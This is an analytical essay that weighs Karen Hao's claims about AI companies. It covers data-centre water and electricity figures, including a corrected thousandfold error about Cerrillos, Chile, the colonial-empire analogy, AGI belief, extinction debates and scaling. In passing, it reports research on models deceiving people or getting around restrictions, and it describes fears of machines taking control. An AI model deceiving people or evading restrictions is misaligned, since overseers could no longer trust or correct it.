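- **Original:** 5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946 ≈ 1,045
- **Corrected:** 5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946,720 ≈ 1.045

Hao discussed the error with Masley in the comments under his post. She said the local water agency had provided the number in response to a freedom of information request. It had looked strange to her too, and a Chilean colleague had asked the agency whether it meant cubic metres, but the agency never answered. Hao printed the number after several Chilean journalists and organisations corroborated it. They may well have been repeating the same faulty figure, in which case their agreement was little evidence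 that it was correct. Dividing the figure by the number of residents would have been a better test.

Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December and took full responsibility. In the new sentence, she writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Masley praised her for dealing with the problem so directly. But people will go on hearing the thousandfold figure in interviews she gave before the correction, such as the one with Democracy Now! in June 2025.

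Masley and Hao still disagree about the 169 litres, which was the most Google could have drawn. Masley notes that Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had a permit for the same daily maximum and used about a fifth of it. He estimates that the Cerrillos data centre would have needed around 3.8 million litres a day. That is about 1.4 billion litres a year (his annual total is higher because of a mistake), or 27 per cent of what the residents used. It would have added less than 3 per cent to demand on the wider water system, which serves about 650,000 people.

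Hao replies that researchers have not agreed on any such discount and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for instance, asked the government of Aragon in Spain to raise the limit for three data centres by 48 per cent.

Masley is probably closer to the truth about normal use. Google reports that one data centre in Iowa consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, more than any of its others, and the Chilean limit works out at 3.9 million. But a water authority in a drought has to plan for what a customer is entitled to take, and "could use" describes that fairly. At the limit, the building would have taken about a tenth as much water as the whole system sold, which gave residents reason to object even without the thousandfold comparison.

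### Water withdrawal and water consumption

Hao corrected a second passage at the same time. The book had said AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, half of what the United Kingdom consumes. Her source, a paper by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, gives those figures for withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source. Consumption is only the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates.

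The difference is so large because the researchers include the power stations that supply the data centres. A power station may draw in a great deal of river water for cooling and discharge nearly all of it again, somewhat warmer. All of that water counts as withdrawal, but only the evaporated part counts as consumption. The paper's projections for 2027, as Masley quotes them, are:

| What the projection counts | Billion cubic metres | Share of withdrawal |
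|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal, data centres and power stations | 4.2–6.6 | 100% |
| Consumption, data centres and power stations | 0.38–0.60 | about 9% |
| Consumption in data centres alone | 0.15–0.28 | about 4% |

Hao now writes that AI could "use" the larger amount and compares it with British withdrawals. This is accurate, though it is the most alarming of the available numbers. Withdrawal matters to engineers who size pipes and issue permits, but consumption is usually more informative for a region running short of water. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher who has studied data centres' water use, told the technology magazine WIRED, in the article that Undark reprinted, that he increasingly thinks power stations' water should not count, because hardly anyone counts it for other industries. He has a point about fair comparisons, but leaving that water out hides a real effect of building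 more data centres.

National totals look small by any of these measures. In *The AI water issue is fake*, Willison quotes Masley's estimate that American data centres accounted for about 0.2 per cent of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023, and most of them served the ordinary internet. Hao's better argument is about location. She told Democracy Now! that Bloomberg had found that two-thirds of new data centres were being built in water-scarce areas. Fengqi You, who studies energy systems at Cornell University, told WIRED that data centres' water use was not a nationwide crisis in the near term but would be "a big problem" in places already short of water.

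Outsiders often can't find out how much water a given data centre uses. In 2022 a city in Oregon fought a newspaper in court for months to keep Google's water use secret, though Google has since started publishing figures for its data centres. Hao did not mention on Democracy Now! some of the ways companies can reduce the strain on water supplies. Amazon, Meta and Apple increasingly cool their computers with treated wastewater. A data centre can also save water by running electric cooling systems, though this raises its power bill.

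### Electricity

In a Reuters interview published in the Oman Observer as *Karen explores AI's role in modern imperialism* (2025), Hao said OpenAI had drafted plans for supercomputers that would draw 5,000 megawatts, about the average demand of New York City. Over a year, 5,000 megawatts adds up to 43.8 terawatt-hours. New York City uses roughly 50 terawatt-hours a year, so her comparison is sound.

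The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. Running at full power all year, one site of the size Hao described would have added more than a tenth to that total. Actual use would be lower, since no data centre runs at full power every hour of the year. The figure for the site's size also comes from a draft plan, so it is evidence of what OpenAI wanted and not a measurement of anything it built.

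Her forecast for the whole industry is less well supported. She told Democracy Now! that, according to McKinsey, data centres would within five years need additional energy equal to two to six times California's annual consumption. If she meant electricity, of which California uses more than 250 terawatt-hours a year, the increase would be about 500 to more than 1,500 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an increase of 530, which is near the bottom of her range.

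Hao added that fossil fuels would supply most of this power and that utilities were already postponing the closure of coal plants. The agency expected renewables to meet nearly half of the growth to 2030, with gas and coal covering much of the rest. On that forecast, "most" is too strong, but data centres would still add considerably to the gas and coal that power stations burn.

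## Historical comparison: AI companies as empires

On their own, low pay in Nairobi and a fight over water in Santiago are two cases of companies treating people badly. Hao thinks they belong to one pattern, and that the pattern is colonial. She set it out most fully in an interview with The Intercept (2026). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. European empires grew rich and powerful by taking resources that belonged to others, exploiting labour, controlling knowledge, and claiming a mission to civilise the world before a worse rival dominated it.
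2. The leading AI companies do all of these things.
3. Doing these things is enough to make an organisation an empire.
4. So the leading AI companies are empires, and the public should take power away from them as well as regulate their products.

Hao never quite says that these practices are enough to make an empire, and most of the dispute about the book is over whether they are. IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires* presents her parallel as a structural comparison, while Hao calls it a metaphor. Unlike a metaphor, which only has to help people notice things, a structural comparison should also let them predict what will happen, for instance that the companies will end up governing people.

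### Resources and labour

Hao first compares AI companies' use of data to the colonial seizure of land and minerals. Companies train models on books, journalism and art without paying for them, and on personal material such as old Flickr albums. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its host disclosed.) Hao told the AI Now Institute that Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, who run the Māori radio station Te Hiku Media, call data "the last frontier of colonization".

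AI companies resemble empires in that they mostly didn't seek consent. The comparison is weaker for what people lose, because a photographer still has her photograph after a company copies it, while a farmer can't work land that a settler has seized. The photographer may lose commissions to an image generator, but that harm is closer to unfair competition than to dispossession. Water and land are finite, but companies usually have to buy them or apply for permits, and residents can contest the applications.

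Hao's closest parallel between AI companies and empires comes from South Africa. She told Tech Policy Press that facial recognition companies, criticized for their errors on darker skin, went there to collect images of Black people's faces. South African scholars described the resulting surveillance as a digital apartheid. This closely resembles a colony, because people supplied the raw material for a technology that others used to control them. But these were not the companies that make chatbots, so the example is weak evidence about OpenAI.

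Hao compares data annotators in Kenya and Venezuela to the people whom empires forced to mine and farm. She told Tech Policy Press that there is only an "ideological subjective reason" for paying researchers millions and annotators $2 an hour. That goes too far, because few people can do frontier research and many can label text. This difference explains most of the pay gap, though it doesn't make the low wage fair.

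Transformer's *Book Review* praises Hao's portraits of Kenyan moderators but finds her comparisons with slavery and colonialism "distasteful" and likely to trivialise both. The sociologist Tibor Dessewffy makes a more useful criticism in *Too early to tell*. He argues that AI companies entered a world economy that was already unequal, and that annotation gave Venezuelans living through hyperinflation some control over their lives but also exposed them to abuse. Unlike enslaved people, annotators could leave, though often to nothing better. A company can still wrong people by profiting from their desperation, even if it doesn't enslave them.

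### Who pays AI researchers

Hao thinks the parallel people most underestimate is control of knowledge. She told Analyse Asia that most AI researchers, including many who stayed in universities, now work for the industry or take its money. She compares this to what would happen "if most climate scientists were bankrolled by the fossil fuel industry". She thinks the money steers research towards what companies want and helps them suppress awkward findings. It also leaves governments without independent experts to check the companies' claims.

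There is decent evidence that money has steered research. *Missing from the Future* (2026), by the political theorist Jodi Dean, draws on the book's account of how companies put large sums into neural networks, the technique behind today's models, and left other approaches short of money. By 2020, 91 per cent of the best-performing models came from industry. But companies also backed neural networks because they worked better on images, speech and language. The 91 per cent figure reflects who could afford to build the best models, but it doesn't measure who could study their faults.

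The best-known case of suppression is Timnit Gebru's. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she lost her job after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Google said she had resigned. One case can't show how common suppression is. In medicine, researchers have found that company-funded drug trials favour the company's product more often than independent trials do. Comparing company-funded and independent AI research in the same way would test Hao's claim far better than counting the researchers on company payrolls.

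Hao's climate comparison understates how hard it is for outsiders to study AI. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so any climatologist with instruments can measure it, but AI companies own the most capable models and keep the training data secret. The comparison is also too harsh in one way, because oil companies wanted the public to think their product was safe, while AI companies' own researchers regularly publish evidence of models deceiving people or getting around restrictions. AI companies have reasons to exaggerate what models can do as well as to play down the harm, so readers can't correct for the bias by adjusting in only one direction.

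Hao also cites a fact that weakens her claim that the industry has captured the AI research profession. She told The Intercept that in a 2025 survey 75 per cent of AI researchers did not think we were on the path to AGI. She probably meant the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which asked the narrower question of whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76 per cent thought it unlikely. In either case, about three-quarters of the researchers surveyed disagreed with the industry's central assumption.

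Hao's comparison with colonial empires includes the destruction of languages. In the book, she describes people who had to give up their own language or risk a beating. She argues that language models speed up such losses because few languages have enough online text to train the models, which gives speakers of other languages a reason to switch to English. The result may be similar, but the cause is neglect rather than force, and developers can remedy it by collecting more data with the speakers' agreement.

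### The civilising mission

AI companies most resemble empires in how they justify themselves. The British, Dutch and French empires each claimed to be morally better than the others, Hao told Tech Policy Press, and used the claim to excuse plunder. OpenAI's founders cast Google as the bad empire, a role Silicon Valley now mostly gives to China. In this story, humanity gets something like heaven if the good side wins and hell if the other side does. Hao recalls that when she asked OpenAI about the Kenyan workers, it replied that such work was necessary to its mission of benefiting humanity.

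OpenAI benefits from the vagueness of its mission. *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*, by the technical writer Tom Johnson on I'd Rather Be Writing, quotes a passage in which Hao compares OpenAI's changing readings of its mission with Napoleon's treatment of the French Revolution's motto. Hao told The Intercept that Altman describes AGI to consumers as a marvellous assistant and to Congress as a cure for cancer. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to earning $100 billion.

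But many organisations that are nothing like empires warn of a worse rival, and sometimes they are right. Hao also believes many people in the industry are sincere, so she can't treat the mission as merely a pretext.

The only historical case Hao develops is the British East India Company. She told Tech Policy Press that it began with trade that benefited both sides, then turned economic leverage into political power and ended up ruling India, until the British state took over. She sees Washington and Silicon Valley using each other in the same way. Johnson and Dessewffy both find the comparison thin, and the company's history weakens it further. The company received its charter in 1600, traded for about a century and a half before it conquered Bengal, and then ruled for about a century, not the "couple hundred years" Hao gives it. Unlike any AI company, it collected taxes and had a private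 army, which numbered more than 200,000 men.

### Conquest, choice and ordinary capitalism

Hao concedes that AI companies "are not engaged in the same overt violence and brutality" as past empires, but says that they too seize precious resources, according to University of Virginia's *Where the 'Empire of AI' is Leading Us*. This weakens her comparison more than she acknowledges, because empires used violence to take things from people who refused. In Cerrillos, people refused and Google halted its project. Hao told The Intercept that protests had blocked more than $60 billion of data centre projects. She meant this as encouragement, but it also suggests that the companies lack an empire's power to overrule people who oppose them.

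Nobody forces people to use ChatGPT either. Dessewffy thinks most users see AI as a convenience and have little interest in its politics. Hao answers that companies sell the public on the "bicycle version of AI" while building the rocket, so people don't knowingly choose the harms. Her reporting supports a better answer, which is that the users and the people harmed are mostly different people, and a subscriber in Ohio can't consent on behalf of a moderator in Nairobi. Using AI is also less of a free choice than it was, at least at work. Most of the tech workers in Johnson's book club thought that anyone who refused to use it would not keep a job for long.

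Governments can still regulate these companies, which colonised peoples could never do to an empire. Hao told Tech Policy Press that she used to recommend federal regulation but no longer relies on it, because the American government now treats AI companies as missionaries for its own expansion. This suggests the government is unwilling rather than unable to regulate them. Her own examples show governments acting with considerable effect. She told Analyse Asia that American export controls had pushed Chinese developers into more efficient methods by denying them the best chips. Dean describes the US government labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026 after the company resisted some military and surveillance uses of its models.

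The hardest objection for Hao is that "corporate power" already describes what she calls empire. A reviewer in Speak Out Socialists' *Book Review* thinks the companies are doing "what all capitalists must do" to stay in business, and Dessewffy wonders whether the empire is just familiar digital capitalism in more dramatic language. Hao disagrees. Drilled says she distinguishes corporate from imperial power, and she told The Intercept that "colonialism is the fusion of capital and ideology". She argues that profit can't explain everything, because the business logic does not fully make sense.

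Reckless spending is weak evidence of ideology, because investors also lost fortunes on railways and dotcoms without believing in a godlike machine. OpenAI's board crisis is better evidence. Sutskever recalled Toner, a director, saying that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission, which directors of an ordinary company don't say. But in that case the ideology worked against the company's expansion. Corporate power explains most of the conduct Hao describes with fewer assumptions. The word "empire" mainly adds a reminder of how far the people who bear the burdens live from those who benefit.

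That may be why even the book's admirers respond more to its reporting than to its theory. Deck found the colonial thesis compelling, though often in the background, and thought it strongest where Hao tied it to particular people and places. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* calls the book a "jaw-dropping indictment", a description that could be accurate even if the companies are not empires.

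### AGI as a belief

Hao bases her argument that the ideology is quasi-religious partly on how its followers talk. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she described a researcher who told her that after AGI "everything becomes perfect". When she asked how AGI would feed people who had no food, he wasn't sure, then suggested cash payments, but by her account never explained who would make them. She said the pessimists assume that human intelligence is pure computation, so enough data and computing power must eventually reproduce it. They expect machines to learn from one another faster than people can and then to rule us, but she found them vague about how software would take control of the physical world. According to Deck, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy of a deceitful superintelligence at two company retreats.

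All this does sound religious. Her separate claim that AGI has no scientific basis rests mainly on scientists' disagreement about what human intelligence is. Transformer objects that most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, so nobody has to define intelligence first.

Events have since weakened her claim. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Fable, a general-purpose Anthropic model, had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to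 build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version that a computer can check line by line.

Hao told Analyse Asia that benchmarks of closed models are "effectively useless" because outsiders can't tell whether a model has memorised the answers. That objection doesn't apply to a problem nobody had solved, because there was no solution to memorise. Who funds the researchers also doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

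These results don't show that AGI has arrived, because mathematics has much clearer tests of success than most jobs do. But Hao's 2025 phrase "purely based on belief" no longer fairly describes the expectation that machines will match people at very demanding mental work, though it still fairly describes the promise that the proceeds will feed the hungry.

### Abundance and extinction

Hao told Bianet that the stories of utopia and apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin", because both portray AI as all-powerful and inevitable. Believers in either story tend to conclude that they should control the technology themselves. She told Democracy Now! that when senators asked Altman about jobs, copyright and the environment, he directed their attention to rogue systems that did not yet exist. The technology writer Paris Marx, in Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), called talk of extinction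 "a mix of science fiction and delusion" and an effective distraction from real harms. Cal Newport makes a similar complaint in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026).

Some of the people who fear extinction most are also among the companies' harshest critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that executives may well exploit talk of danger, but that the executives' motives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". Researchers were also giving these warnings years before the companies existed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic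 nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

A cynical motive does not make a warning false, but Hao's historical argument is stronger. Fear of what Google might build helped to create OpenAI, and fear of what OpenAI might build helped to create Anthropic, so people who feared a race added competitors to it. This history is a strong argument against answering the danger by building the technology first, but not against the position of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want nobody to build it.

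The claim of distraction also looks weaker than it did in 2025. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside the AI labs increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm, and that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which the companies are unlikely to want. Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres before extinction became a mainstream topic, so they seem able to worry about both. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the "AI ethics" camp, which often dismisses AGI as science fiction or a scam, also wants regulation. That camp and the people warning of extinction could support many of the same laws.

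### Scaling and specialised systems

Hao calls scaling "completely scientifically and technically unnecessary", though she granted on Analyse Asia that it gives companies predictable gains. Her main evidence is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported training a model in the same class as American ones for about $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, not staff or earlier experiments. The model was also very large and general-purpose, so it shows that companies can build such models much more cheaply, but not that the world can do without them.

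Anthropic has since supplied better evidence for the first claim. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. This also supports Hao in a second way, because outsiders had guessed wrong about something that only the company could correct.

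But 10²⁶ operations is still a lot. The number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of pieces of text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion pieces, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so Anthropic's ceiling is about thirty times higher. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. Large amounts of computing power therefore seem necessary, even if scaling at the rate the companies advertise may not be.

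Hao prefers AI systems built for a single task. On Democracy Now!, she cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, which learned only from amino acid sequences and protein structures and led to a Nobel Prize. Te Hiku Media built a Māori speech recogniser from a couple of hundred hours of recordings, after asking the community whether it wanted one and getting each contributor's consent. In August 2026, Hao told Ajeet Mahale in *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability* that decolonial AI has to be local.

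Such systems work well when someone can define the task and already has good data, which in AlphaFold's case took laboratories decades to produce. They help less when nobody knows in advance what kind of reasoning a problem needs, as with an open conjecture. Johnson was not persuaded that community projects could compete, and noted that OpenAI had also started with altruistic aims. Dean, who likes the book, doubts that dispersed AI would do much about concentrated wealth, because people made similar promises about the early web and it produced today's tech billionaires.

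What large models can do is a separate question from whether the harm they cause is justified. A proof about waves does not help a Kenyan moderator with insomnia, and Hao's complaint on his behalf would still apply if every model worked perfectly. Companies could also avoid much of the harm without giving up the capability. OpenAI could have paid the moderators several times as much and trained the same model. Hao told Analyse Asia that Google eventually agreed not to use fresh water to cool its proposed data centre in Chile. Electricity use is harder to avoid, because more training and more users require more of it however well a company treats its workers and neighbours.
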